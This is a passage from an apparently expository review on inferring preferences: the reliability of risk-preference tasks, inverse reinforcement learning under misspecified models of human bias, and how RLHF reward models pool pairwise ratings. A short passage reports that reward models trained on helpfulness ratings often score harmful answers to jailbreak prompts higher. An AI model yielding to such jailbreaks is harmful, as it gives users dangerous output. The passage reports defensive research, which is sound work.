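| Choice task and self-rating | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| Choice task and reported habit | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| Two self-ratings | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| Two reported habits | 0.21 | 0.60 |
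| Self-rating and reported habit | 0.06 | 0.60 |

Defenders of choice tasks can reply that unreliable measures can't correlate highly even if the trait is perfectly stable. The table supports this for pairs of tasks, since 0.20 is close to 0.25. But noise can't explain why tasks barely correlate with habits. Bagaïni and colleagues also found that reliability explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in agreement between pairs of measures. That makes sense if many of the pairs have little in common, because removing noise from two measures raises their correlation only if they share something.

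In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) gave 39 measures of risk preference to 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin, and retested 109 of them six months later. The choice tasks had an average retest correlation of 0.46, compared with 0.68 for self-ratings. If low reliability were the only problem, two tasks measuring the same trait should correlate at about 0.46, but the actual average was 0.08. When the researchers ranked everyone on each task and averaged each person's ranks, the result looked almost the same as if the ranks had been assigned at random. Correcting for unreliability raised the correlations, but the gap between tasks and self-ratings remained.

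The two studies' findings probably differ because of the tasks they used. Nearly all the tasks in the long-running surveys concerned money. Frey and colleagues used a more varied set, including lotteries, a balloon game, a card game and a test of reactions to traffic. Their lottery tasks did have something in common, so noise may explain much of the disagreement between similar tasks but not between very different ones.

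Noise doesn't fully explain the tasks' low reliability, because combining tasks should average much of it out. Five tasks that measured the same thing, each with a reliability of 0.25, would have a combined reliability of about 0.63. But when Frey and colleagues extracted what the lottery tasks had in common, the combined score was not much more stable over six months than the separate tasks. By contrast, a general factor based mostly on self-ratings had a retest correlation of 0.85.

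### Do fitted parameters do better than raw choices?

Most of these task scores are simple counts, such as the number of safe choices. In 2017, Andreas Pedroni and colleagues tested whether fitted parameters do better, as a supporter of structural estimation would expect. In a companion to the Basel and Berlin study, they fitted cumulative prospect theory to people's choices on different tasks. The parameters did not improve the agreement between tasks, as Palminteri and Chevallier recount in *Can We Infer Inter-Individual Differences in Risk-Taking From Behavioral Tasks?* (2018).

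Palminteri and Chevallier think the choice of model may partly explain the inconsistency across tasks. Pedroni and colleagues applied the same equations to every task, and those equations assume that earlier choices and feedback don't affect a person's attitude to risk. A change in one parameter can also offset a change in another. These are good reasons to try other models, but they don't justify carrying a prospect-theory parameter from one task to another.

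Within a single task, fitting a model can measure risk aversion much more reliably than counting choices. Mkrtchian, Valton and Roiser (2023), in *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters*, had 49 people choose between sure sums and even-chance gambles, then repeat the task two weeks later. They used 90 choices to find the offers between which each person was nearly indifferent, and fitted the model to 120 more choices around that point. Fitted risk aversion had a test-retest reliability of 0.78, compared with about 0.6 for the share of gambles people accepted.

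Fitting both sessions together in a hierarchical model raised the figure for risk aversion to 0.90. It also raised the figures for the raw choices to just over 0.7, so some of the gain came from the hierarchical modeling rather than from prospect theory.

However, better statistical methods don't make parameters agree across tasks. In *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, Pike, Board and colleagues (2026) gave five tasks to 548 people, 115 of whom repeated them after two weeks. Modelling both sessions together raised the parameters' average reliability from 0.43 to 0.64, although reliability stayed at zero for three of the four parameters in one task. Several tasks had a parameter that works like choice consistency. The strongest correlation between two of these was 0.23, or 0.35 when the researchers modelled the two tasks together. A person's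 consistency in one task may therefore only weakly predict their consistency in another.

The study shows that a parameter can pass a recovery test and a retest and still mean something different in another task. Only one of the five tasks measured risk aversion, so the study doesn't show whether risk aversion holds across tasks.

### Noise or a changing person

Another possibility, according to Palminteri and Chevallier, is that tasks correctly measure an attitude that keeps changing. They describe a person's attitude at any moment as a weighted sum of a lasting trait, slow changes with age, temporary states, the time of day and chance.

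Slow change can't be the main reason for the low reliability of choice tasks, because the estimate of 0.25 already excludes its effect. Bagaïni and colleagues also found that task correlations were low from the start and fell less over the years than those for self-ratings and habits.

Rapid change is harder to rule out, because the effect of a mood that lasts an afternoon looks like noise in a yearly survey. Schurr, Reznik and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic computational phenotyping of human cognition*, had 90 people do seven tasks every week for 12 weeks and report their moods. Risk attitude in a lottery task had a stability of 0.95. People took more risks as they gained practice, but the researchers reported no clear effect of mood on risk attitude.

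The 0.95 figure is probably too high for people in general. The model grouped each person's sessions together, which pulls the weekly estimates towards that person's own average. When Schurr and colleagues treated every session as a separate person's, stability fell for all the parameters in the study, in most cases to a level they class as poor. Mkrtchian and colleagues warn that individual estimates from a joint model can look more reliable than they are.

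The lottery result also excludes about a third of participants, who almost always chose the safer ticket. Their choices were very consistent, but we can infer little about their curvature from them because any sufficiently low α predicts the same choices.

Other studies have found some change within a day or from one day to the next. *Risk taking for potential losses but not gains increases with time of day* (2023) found that people took more risks later in the day when they stood to lose, but not when they could only gain. In *Rapid and reliable computational markers of decision-making for predicting daily smoking behavior*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) followed 79 smokers who were trying to quit. Each day for five to six weeks, the smokers used their phones to make a few dozen choices selected by an adaptive procedure. The fitted parameters varied moderately from day to day but were more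 consistent than the smokers' reports of their mood, stress and craving.

These results suggest that many tasks are poor measures of individuals. One reason, according to Palminteri and Chevallier, is that experimenters usually want a task to have the same effect on everyone, and a task like that is bad at telling people apart. Longer tasks with offers tailored to each person give much more consistent results on a retest. But even a reliable task may measure something narrow. In *A Proof-of-Concept Ecological Momentary Assessment Study of Day-Level Dynamics in Value-Based Decision-Making* (2022), a study of people with opioid addiction, tolerance for risky gains had an average correlation of only −0.16 with tolerance for risky losses. If a single curvature governed both, as some versions of prospect theory assume, people who took more risks with gains would reliably take fewer with losses.

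There is very little evidence on whether a fitted parameter stays stable over years. Only about 2 per cent of the retest correlations that Bagaïni and colleagues collected came from choice tasks, and those correlations mostly covered shorter intervals. The study by Schurr and colleagues lasted three months.

### From one task to another domain

A fitted parameter can be useful for predicting choices within the same task. Mkrtchian and colleagues used each person's parameters from the first session to predict that person's choices two weeks later. On average, the model gave a probability of 68 per cent to the option the person chose, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It did significantly worse with other people's parameters or the group average. This is better evidence for individual measurement than Garagnani's short tasks provided, especially since the offers were close to each person's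 point of indifference, which made the choices hard to predict.

The same success doesn't extend to risky habits. With a correlation of 0.02, scores on a choice task account for less than 0.1 per cent of the differences in habits. Among the smokers, higher risk tolerance in the phone task on one day did not predict more smoking the next day.

Two other parameters from the phone tasks predicted smoking behavior better. Smokers smoked more on the day after they were more willing to accept unknown probabilities, and those who discounted delayed rewards less were more likely to have quit by the end. So a parameter fitted in one domain can sometimes predict behavior in another, but researchers have to test each case.

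Crosetto advises researchers who only need a rough control for risk attitudes to ask people directly. Self-ratings are more reliable than tasks, but Palminteri and Chevallier suspect that different self-ratings agree partly because the questions are similar and people want to appear consistent. Self-ratings also had an average correlation of only 0.06 with reported habits in the pooled surveys. One reason is that habits also depend on opportunity. For example, someone without a car can't drive recklessly, however much they like risk.

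Both kinds of measure usually agreed better when they concerned the same area of life. The adviser could reasonably use the woman's curvature to predict which coin flips she will accept next month. For her pension, the adviser would do better to ask her about investments and look at what she did with her savings the last time the market fell.

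## What a wrong model of the person costs, and whether errors can be learned

A fitted parameter can stay the same for years and still mislead, because every fit depends on a model of how a person's preferences lead to her choices. No such model is perfect, so the practical question is how much harm its errors do.

### Giving in at the doughnut shop

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes someone who sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and gives in. Suppose an office worker values lunch at the café at 24 and a doughnut at 10. She discounts hyperbolically, so a reward *t* minutes away is worth 1/(1 + *t*) of its full value to her. The café is five minutes away, and the doughnut shop is three minutes away on the same road.

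| Where she is | Value of the doughnut | Value of the café |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the office | 10/4 = 2.5 | 24/6 = 4 |
| At the door of the doughnut shop | 10 | 24/3 = 8 |

She leaves for the café, but if she follows a softmax with a β of 1, she gives in and buys a doughnut 88 per cent of the time. An analyst who records only what she buys, and assumes that a two-minute delay makes no difference to her, will conclude that the doughnut is worth 2 more to her than the café, when it is actually worth 14 less. Recording another year of her lunches would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong estimate.

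### Which mistakes are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors in the model have this effect. Let *f* be the analyst's model, which turns a reward into a policy, and let *g* be the way the person really does it. The analyst sees the policy that *g* produces and looks for a reward from which *f* would produce the same one. His model is robust to the error if

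$$f(R_1)=g(R_2)\;\Rightarrow\;R_1\equiv R_2$$

The definition requires any reward *R*₁ that could be inferred from the person's behavior to be equivalent to her true reward *R*₂. It also requires that the inferred reward would be equivalent if the model were correct, and that the person never behaves in a way the model rules out. Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. Under the weaker one, two rewards must have the same best policies, and under the stricter one, they must rank all policies in the same order.

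| Model the analyst assumes | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if she takes the best action most often in every situation | A wrong choice consistency |
| Maximum entropy | No simple rule | A wrong choice consistency |

Boltzmann rationality performs well under the weaker standard. Even if a person chose carefully in the morning and carelessly at night, the analyst would still find her best policy. The office worker does not meet the condition in the table, because she usually takes the worse option at the door of the shop.

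A wrong value for choice consistency (β) is harmless by both standards in the situations the analyst has observed, because it only rescales the inferred rewards. This may not hold in new situations. In the coin-flip example, a wrong β came with a wrong curvature, so the forecast was wrong once the sure sum fell to 30 dollars.

Errors about the discount factor, or about where the person thinks her actions lead, are harmful even by the weaker standard. Suppose an analyst believes that a commuter expects her bus to be late half the time, and her behaviour implies that the trip is worth 5 to her on average. A reward of 10 for a punctual bus and 0 for a late one would fit, and so would the reverse. If she actually expects one late bus in ten, the trip is worth 9 under the first reward and 1 under the second. A wrong discount factor is similarly harmful, as in the lift and garden example.

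These theorems require the inferred reward to have exactly the right best policies. The later *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that, under most models, an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor, in the account of where actions lead or in the observed policy can leave the inferred reward far off. Skalse and Abate had earlier expected a nearly correct discount factor to give nearly correct results.

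### Worst cases and typical cases

The lack of a guarantee against large errors doesn't show that they are common. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove both pessimistic and optimistic results. In the pessimistic one, they show that for any set of recorded actions on a continuous scale, such as the angle of a steering wheel, they can construct a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the analyst's model in every situation, but whose inferred reward has a squared error more than half the maximum possible.

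The construction gives the person a slight extra tendency towards precisely the actions on record. A driver would need a bias towards turning the wheel by 14.2 degrees that disappeared at 14.3. Hong and colleagues think real people are unlikely to behave like this, so they also prove an upper bound for better-behaved cases:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[D_{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\bigr]$$

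The left side is the average squared gap between the inferred reward parameters and the true ones. On the right, *D* measures how far the person's policy π\* is from the assumed policy, averaged over the situations she encounters. The constant *c* is large when small changes in the reward have a clear effect on behaviour. If the bound holds, a better model of the person lowers the limit on the error.

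The bound requires, roughly, that once raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further never makes the action more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a simple maze that breaks this rule, in which going up is best when the unknown reward is below 4 or above 6 but not in between. They also assume that the reward would be identifiable if the model were correct, which excludes cases where several rewards fit the same behaviour.

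Even where it applies, the bound can be very loose. One of the paper's test mazes had five actions, an unknown reward between 1 and 4, and a discount factor of 0.98. If the person used 0.97 instead, the paper's formula for short-sighted people would only limit *D* to at most about 670. The squared error in the reward can't exceed 9 in that maze, so unless *c* is large, the bound gives no useful information about the size of the error.

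The experiments are more encouraging. Hong and colleagues collected games from ten people playing Lunar Lander, in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers then tried to infer the pad's location from the program's play. They started with a model that assumed near-perfect skill and mixed in more and more of the imitation program. The error in the inferred location shrank as the model came closer to matching the program.

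This supports the idea that better models give better inferences, but it is an easy test because mixing in the correct answer shrinks all the model's errors at once. A psychologist who improves a model usually corrects one bias and leaves the others, and the remaining errors may no longer cancel out.

### When inference is worse than none

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared how much harm different errors do by simulating eight departures from rationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. In each of 20 small random environments, an observer watched up to 30 actions and had to work out which of 64 possible rewards the person was pursuing. They scored the observer by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward, so lower scores are better. An observer that ignores the behaviour and treats all 64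 rewards as equally likely scores 4.16.

Observers who wrongly assumed noisy rationality could do worse than this. In one maze, a short-sighted person headed for a nearby reward because the larger one lay beyond her planning horizon. The observer assumed she had considered both, and so inferred that she valued the nearby reward nearly as much as the distant one, or more.

Knowing the bias approximately was often enough to avoid the worst results. In many cases, an observer who knew the kind of bias but not its strength did better than one who assumed noisy rationality. The same was true of an observer who knew that a person was short-sighted but confused a low discount factor with a limited planning horizon. So an analyst who knows that the office worker gives in to nearby temptations, but assumes the wrong discount curve, may still conclude that she prefers the café.

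### Options the person never considered

A model can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she hasn't noticed a cheaper pack beside them that contains more peanuts. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging.

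Suppose the robot assumes a β of 2 and starts out thinking it equally likely that she prefers the flashy pack by 1 or the cheap pack by 1. After she buys the flashy pack once, the robot is 88 per cent confident that she prefers that pack. It should still be at 50 per cent, because someone who notices only one option doesn't reveal a preference between the two by taking it.

Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in four grids containing lava, where reaching the goal was worth 2. A simulated person demonstrated the best route among those she had considered, and the robot inferred her reward from a different list of routes. The table shows how much the robot lost compared with one that knew which routes she had considered. A negative number means the error happened to help.

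| Was the best route available to her? | Robot's error about her options | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves some out | 0.04 | not reported |
| Yes | Adds some | −0.04 | not reported |
| Yes | Adds some and leaves others out | −0.001 | 1.17 |
| No | Adds some | 0.23 | 1.64 |
| No | Adds some and leaves others out | 2.06 | 24.73 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so most errors didn't change what the robot did. The large losses in the last row came from cases in which the person chose the better of two bad routes, while the other routes on the robot's list were all better. Her route was the longest on that list and had the most lava, so the robot inferred that she liked long walks and lava. This can't happen if the list includes every route she considered, because it would then include a worse route that she rejected.

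Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest that a robot should err towards assuming too many options. This is sensible protection against the worst case, but it can still lead to mistakes, as in the peanuts example, where the robot counted a pack the shopper hadn't noticed among the shopper's options.

### Inferring the goal and the bias together

An analyst who suspects a bias can include it in the model. Evans and colleagues let the observer consider many kinds of person at once. Each has her own utilities *U*, beliefs *b*, strength of discounting *k* and choice consistency β, and a type *Y* that says whether she discounts and whether she foresees her own lapses. The observer gives each combination a starting probability and updates it by Bayes' rule:

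$$P(U,b,k,Y,\beta\mid\text{actions})\;\propto\;P(\text{actions}\mid U,b,k,Y,\beta)\,P(U,b,k,Y,\beta)$$

Unlike her purchases, the office worker's route now provides evidence about what she wanted. Suppose the doughnut shop has a second branch two minutes from her office in the other direction. If she had set out to buy a doughnut, she would have gone there. Walking towards the café and then buying a doughnut makes more sense if she wanted to go to the café and didn't foresee that she would give in to temptation.

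A colleague with the same tastes who does foresee it would behave differently. She knows that if she takes the direct road she will end up with a doughnut in three minutes, worth 2.5 to her, and that the nearer branch offers one worth 3.3. Reaching the café by a six-minute route that avoids both shops is worth 24/7, or about 3.4, so she takes the detour. An analyst who assumed her choices were merely noisy would have to call the extra minute a mistake.

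Evans and colleagues tested their method on three lunch choices by one simulated person, who ate doughnuts twice and took a detour to the café once. Their model gave a 59 per cent probability that she preferred the café, while a model without inconsistent discounting favoured doughnuts. They showed the same choices to 50 people, and 54 per cent thought she preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so this result is compatible with an even split and only weakly supports the idea that people reason like the model.

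In another experiment, 71 people wrote their own explanations of a single walk without knowing what the walker knew. They mentioned temptation less often than false beliefs or ordinary preferences. Some thought the walker hadn't known about the nearer doughnut shop, and others thought he had been heading for a noodle shop and found it closed. The model also ranked these explanations above temptation. This agreement is evidence of how people interpret each other, but not that their interpretations are correct, since the walker was a drawing with no preferences to check.

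The method avoids the impossibility theorem because it considers only a short list of possible kinds of people, none of whom always chooses what they want least. If the real person doesn't match any kind on the list, the method will pick the nearest one. An office worker who stops at the doughnut shop because her friend works there would look like someone with poor self-control.

An analyst can add attitudes to risk in the same way. Most inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people care only about the average reward, but Sumeet Singh and colleagues developed a risk-sensitive version in 2018. Suppose a driver can choose between a motorway that usually takes 20 minutes but takes 60 on one day in ten, and back roads that always take 30. The motorway averages 24 minutes. If she takes the back roads, a model without risk sensitivity can explain her choice only by a hidden attraction worth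 at least 6 minutes, and it may keep recommending them after the traffic jams have gone. A risk-sensitive model can attribute her choice to the bad days, but only if it uses the right figure for how often she thinks they happen.

### Learning the errors from tasks with known goals

Writing down every bias by hand is impractical, so Rohin Shah and colleagues asked in 2019 whether a machine could learn the planner from data. If researchers know what a person is trying to achieve in some tasks, perhaps because they pay her to achieve it, they can train a neural network to predict her actions, including her mistakes, from her goal. In a new task, they keep the trained network fixed and search for the goal that makes it predict her actions.

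If this worked, it would make it possible to tell a person's goals from their errors, because the first set of tasks would identify the errors independently. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues ran into significant practical difficulties. According to Chan and colleagues, the benefit over assuming noisy rationality was very limited, and Shah and colleagues blamed the neural network, which was a more fragile planner than an exact calculation. Hong and colleagues add that learning biases without any prior knowledge of them proved difficult.

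Better neural networks may solve the engineering problem. A harder problem is that the person has to make the same kinds of mistakes in both sets of tasks. Pike and colleagues found that choice consistency carries over only weakly from task to task. Someone who is patient in a paid game may also be impatient when she is hungry, and using a planner learned from the game to infer her preferences from her lunch choices would then give wrong results.

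### Errors that reveal more than perfection

Chan and colleagues found that a biased person's preferences are often easier to infer than a perfectly rational person's, provided the observer has the right model of the biased person's errors. In the random environments, seven of the eight biases made inference better than full rationality did, at some strength and with enough data. The exception was a version of prospect theory.

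They also simulated a driver merging into a lane between two cars. The observer knew how many steps ahead the driver planned and had to infer which of four weights she gave to keeping up speed. The first column of results converts their scores into the typical probability that the observer assigned to the true weight. The second column comes from a different method of inference and measures how closely the inferred reward matched the true one in direction, where 1 is a perfect match.

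| Steps the driver plans ahead | Probability given to the true weight | Match with the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.999 |
| 5 | 44% | 0.940 |
| 7 | 25% | 0.350 |

The most far-sighted driver's choices revealed almost nothing about her weight on speed, since guessing among the four weights would also be right 25 per cent of the time. She merged in much the same way whichever weight she had. The short-sighted drivers also merged when they cared little about speed, but when they cared a lot they tried to overtake by going off the road, so their mistake was informative about what they wanted.

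The advantage disappears if the observer doesn't know about the short-sightedness. Chan and colleagues suggest that people could learn to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task to a robot. Doing so would be risky on a real road, and would work only if people could imitate the bias as precisely as the robot's model requires.

Uncertainty can help in a similar way. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, study people who make yes-or-no decisions without knowing all the facts and who consider some kinds of mistake worse than others. They prove that an observer needs to see fewer decisions to learn how a person weighs these mistakes when the decisions are more uncertain.

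Consider a doctor deciding whether to treat patients who may be ill. Say that treating a healthy patient costs 1 and failing to treat an ill one costs *c*. She should treat whenever the probability of illness is above

$$\frac{1}{1+c}$$

If every patient is almost certainly ill or almost certainly healthy, doctors with very different values of *c* will make the same decisions. Their decisions differ in doubtful cases. A doctor who starts treating at a 10 per cent chance of illness considers a missed illness nine times as bad as a needless treatment, and one who starts at 20 per cent considers it four times as bad.

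Laidlaw and Russell show that decisions made under uncertainty can identify a person's exact preferences even if she isn't an optimal decision-maker. But the observer still needs to know something about the doctor's beliefs. If she treats a patient whose risk is 10 per cent because she thinks it is 20, an observer who doesn't know this will think she fears missing an illness more than she does.

### People who are still learning

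Some errors fade with practice. A person who has just joined a film service picks many films she doesn't enjoy, and an observer who treats all her choices alike will take her early mistakes as evidence of her tastes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* shows that a very simple rule, assuming that she likes best whatever she chose last time, can work if her average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero.

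The rule works because the observer's guesses are her own choices delayed by one step. Suppose her choices over 1,000 evenings fall short of her favourite by a total of 30, on a scale where no choice can fall short by more than 1. An observer who copies her choice from the previous evening will fall short by at most 31, where the extra 1 allows for the first guess. If her best choice depends on the situation, such as whether she is watching with her children, the observer has to make a first guess in each situation.

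An observer using the rule can't learn how she ranks the rest, because once she has found her favourite she has no reason to keep trying the others. A service that loses the rights to her favourite film would have to guess what to offer instead. The rule also fails when errors persist. If the office worker has given in to doughnuts every day for ten years, an observer who copies yesterday's lunch will repeat her error.

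### People who attend to only some features

People can't concentrate on everything at once when they show a robot how to do something. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person guiding a robot arm that carries coffee across a table. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the arm sometimes passes close to a laptop and sometimes stays far from it. The robot can't tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or wasn't thinking about it.

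Their model shows why. It gives each feature *i* of a movement, such as its distance from the laptop, its own weight θ and its own level of attention β:

$$P(\text{movement})\;\propto\;\exp\Bigl(\sum_i\beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i\Bigr)$$

Here φ is the amount of the feature in the movement. Only the product of β and θ affects behaviour, so zero attention and zero interest have the same effect.

Merker and colleagues avoid this problem by having the robot ask the person. The robot first looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, because people vary less in the things they are trying to control. A language model removes features that are unlikely to matter, such as the distance to an apple. The robot then names the feature it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations that take it into account.

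Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. When the robot named the neglected feature, their new demonstrations improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. New demonstrations worsened it by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance and by 0.016 when it only showed its current behaviour. The differences are statistically clear but small. The researchers told participants beforehand that all the features mattered and made sure the robot always named the right one, so the study doesn't test how people respond when the robot asks about something they don't care about.

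*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a second paper by the same researchers, replaces the extra demonstrations with choices between two movements. The robot keeps what it learned about well-demonstrated features, discards what it inferred about neglected ones, and picks the questions whose answers would be most informative. In simulations, this improved the learned reward over a standard method by an average of 13.0 per cent after five questions, and by 30.8 per cent in the best case. When another twelve people answered such questions, their answers gave better results if the robot also told them which feature to concentrate on.

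But directing attention can backfire. In simulations where only one feature needed clarifying, the benefit of the explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined. Someone who thinks only about the laptop reveals that she wants the robot arm to stay away from it, but not how much spilled coffee she would accept to keep it away. One participant said she wasn't sure how much to prioritise the feature over the others. Answers to such questions also have their own biases, which the robot would need to model.

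### What the observer has to know already

Each of these methods relies on an assumption about the person that her behaviour alone can't confirm. For each method, the table gives a case in which the assumption would be false.

| Method | What the observer must assume | A person who breaks the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring the bias with the goal | Her real bias is on the list | She buys doughnuts out of habit, and the list has no habits |
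| Modelling her attitude to risk | She knows the odds | She avoids the café because she wrongly thinks it is usually full |
| Learning her errors from other tasks | She makes the same errors everywhere | She plans well at work and badly at lunch |
| Treating her as a learner | Her mistakes fade | She has regretted the same lunch for ten years |
| Asking about neglected features | She knows what she wants when asked | She says whatever sounds healthy |

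Researchers can check some of these assumptions with other evidence. They could ask the office worker how full she expects the café to be, or let her order lunch the evening before. If she ordered the evening before, she would hardly mind a short extra delay, like the student planning her essay ten days ahead, so she would order from the café.

But that order would not settle what she wants. Evans and colleagues treat the undiscounted values as her preferences, which makes the café her goal and the doughnut a lapse. Her choices fit equally well with the view that she wants a doughnut when she is hungry and that her evening plans are the mistake.

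## What pairwise ratings reveal when they train AI systems

Companies that train language models have raters read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses many such choices to build a reward function, then trains the model to produce answers that receive a high reward.

### From comparisons to a reward

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes three stages of training a language model with pairwise ratings. Developers first train the model to imitate good example answers. They then fit a reward model, a neural network that gives any answer a score, to the raters' choices. Finally, they adjust the language model so its answers score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started.

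The second stage uses a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If *r(A)* and *r(B)* are the rewards of two answers, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-[r(A)-r(B)]}}$$

This is the softmax rule for two options, with choice consistency β fixed at 1. An answer that scores 1 higher than the other should be chosen 73 per cent of the time.

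As in inverse reinforcement learning, fixing β is a convention, because the ratings determine only the product of β and the difference in reward.

The ratings also don't determine the level of the rewards. Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) give an example in *PerSPL* in which a model scores two answers to one question 101 and 100, and two answers to another question 1 and 0. The model ranks both pairs correctly, but its scores imply that the worse answer to the first question is far better than the better answer to the second, a comparison no rater made.

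Rawat points out that even the differences between scores are reliable only for the kinds of answers that raters compared. If raters saw only short, polite answers, the network's score for a long, rude one is an extrapolation.

### Ten raters, one score

Most reward models pool the choices of many raters. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the result as a single score fitted to the shares of the population that prefer each answer. Suppose 6 of 10 raters slightly prefer A, 4 strongly prefer B, and each always picks the answer she prefers. The pooled model gives A a lead of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If a slight preference is worth 1 to a rater and a strong one is worth 10, B is better by an average of 3.4 per rater, but this can't be inferred from their choices. The model would give A the same lead if all ten raters mildly preferred A and each chose it six times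 in ten.

Inconsistent raters would reveal more. If these ten followed the softmax with a β of 1, the six would pick B 27 per cent of the time and the four would almost never pick A. The pooled model would then score B 0.25 higher than A.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the rater is. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs of answers, a reward model trained on all raters' pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count. This voting rule scores each candidate by the share of voters who prefer it to another candidate, averaged over the other candidates.

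Under this rule, the order of two answers can depend on a third. For example, all ten raters may prefer B to a new answer C, while the four who dislike A prefer C to A. A then wins 60 per cent of its comparisons on average, and B wins 70 per cent (40 per cent against A and 100 per cent against C). The fitted model puts B ahead of A by about 0.30, although six of the ten raters still prefer A to B.

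The pooled ranking matches the ranking by average utility in some cases, for instance if raters' departures from the average are independent and follow the same bell curve for every answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a case where the rankings differ, in which a chatbot helps students apply to college and most of its users come from high-income families. These users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for poorer students, so the pooled reward teaches the chatbot to mention it less. This benefits the majority slightly but greatly harms the students who need the grant. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone.

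Sometimes no score can fit a group's pooled choices. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong and Yu, 2026) notes that a group can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A even if each member's ranking is consistent. A reward model that distinguishes answers more finely can fit the ratings better, but it also exposes more of these conflicts.

Hidden context can make a system less safe. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which some raters picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They tested reward models on "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the helpfulness ratings scored the harmful answer higher in 52 per cent of cases, compared with 4 per cent for one trained only on the harmlessness ratings and 25 per cent for one trained on both.

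They then trained a model that gives each answer a range of possible rewards, with a wider range when raters seem to disagree. Judging answers by the bottom of the range reduced the 25 per cent figure to 13 per cent, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 per cent. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that comparisons alone can't determine both the average and the spread when rewards follow a bell curve. Adding data on how often an answer meets each of two fixed standards makes it possible to determine both.

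### A reward for each person

The obvious remedy for pooling is to fit a reward to each person. Since one person supplies too few comparisons to train a whole reward model, many methods learn a few reward functions φ that everyone shares and give each person *u* her own weights:

$$r_u(x,y)=\sum_k w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, look for starting weights that can be quickly adapted to a new person using a few ratings. Xu and colleagues add a large pool of unrated answers. Their model predicts which of these each person would like and trains on its confident predictions. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, split each person's weights into a shared part and a personal part so they could remove the personal part and see what it contributed.

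The table shows the share of held-out comparisons in which each reward scored the person's preferred answer higher. The figures from Xu and colleagues are for people who were in the training data.

| Ratings | Study | Pooled or shared reward | Personal reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM (conversations with chatbots) | Cai and colleagues | 64.4% | 65.3% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | Cai and colleagues | 67.8% | 69.6% |
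| Summaries of Reddit posts | Xu and colleagues | 63.2% | 70.7% |
| Chatbot Arena (conversations) | Xu and colleagues | 80.3% | 83.0% |
| Community Alignment (conversations) | Eldagla and colleagues | 67% | 67% |

Much of the 7.5-point gain on Reddit summaries comes from the weakness of the pooled model it was measured against. Cai and colleagues' pooled model scored 67.8 per cent on ratings from the same source. Xu and colleagues' method could also learn from the unrated answers, which the pooled model could not. Part of the gain that Cai and colleagues report seems to come from a newer base model. With the older base model that most of the competing methods used, their personal rewards scored 64.9 per cent on PRISM and 68.8 per cent on Reddit.

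Eldagla and colleagues found that removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Including it brought no gain even among the 37 people with at least 250 comparisons each. Their method can detect strong differences. With simulated raters who often wanted opposite things, personal rewards were right 91 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for a single shared reward. The differences between the real raters may have been weaker, or of a kind that a weighted sum can't capture.

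A test with real users gave a similar result. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the PRISM raters two years later and had them talk to four models without knowing which was which. One model was trained on the person's own ratings, one was trained on everyone's pooled ratings, one was generic, and one was generic but given a written description of the user. When participants picked the best first response, they chose the personal model 31.8 per cent of the time, the pooled one 28.5, the generic one 22.0 and the one with the description 17.7. After longer conversations, the personal and pooled models no longer differed significantly in how often people ranked them first.

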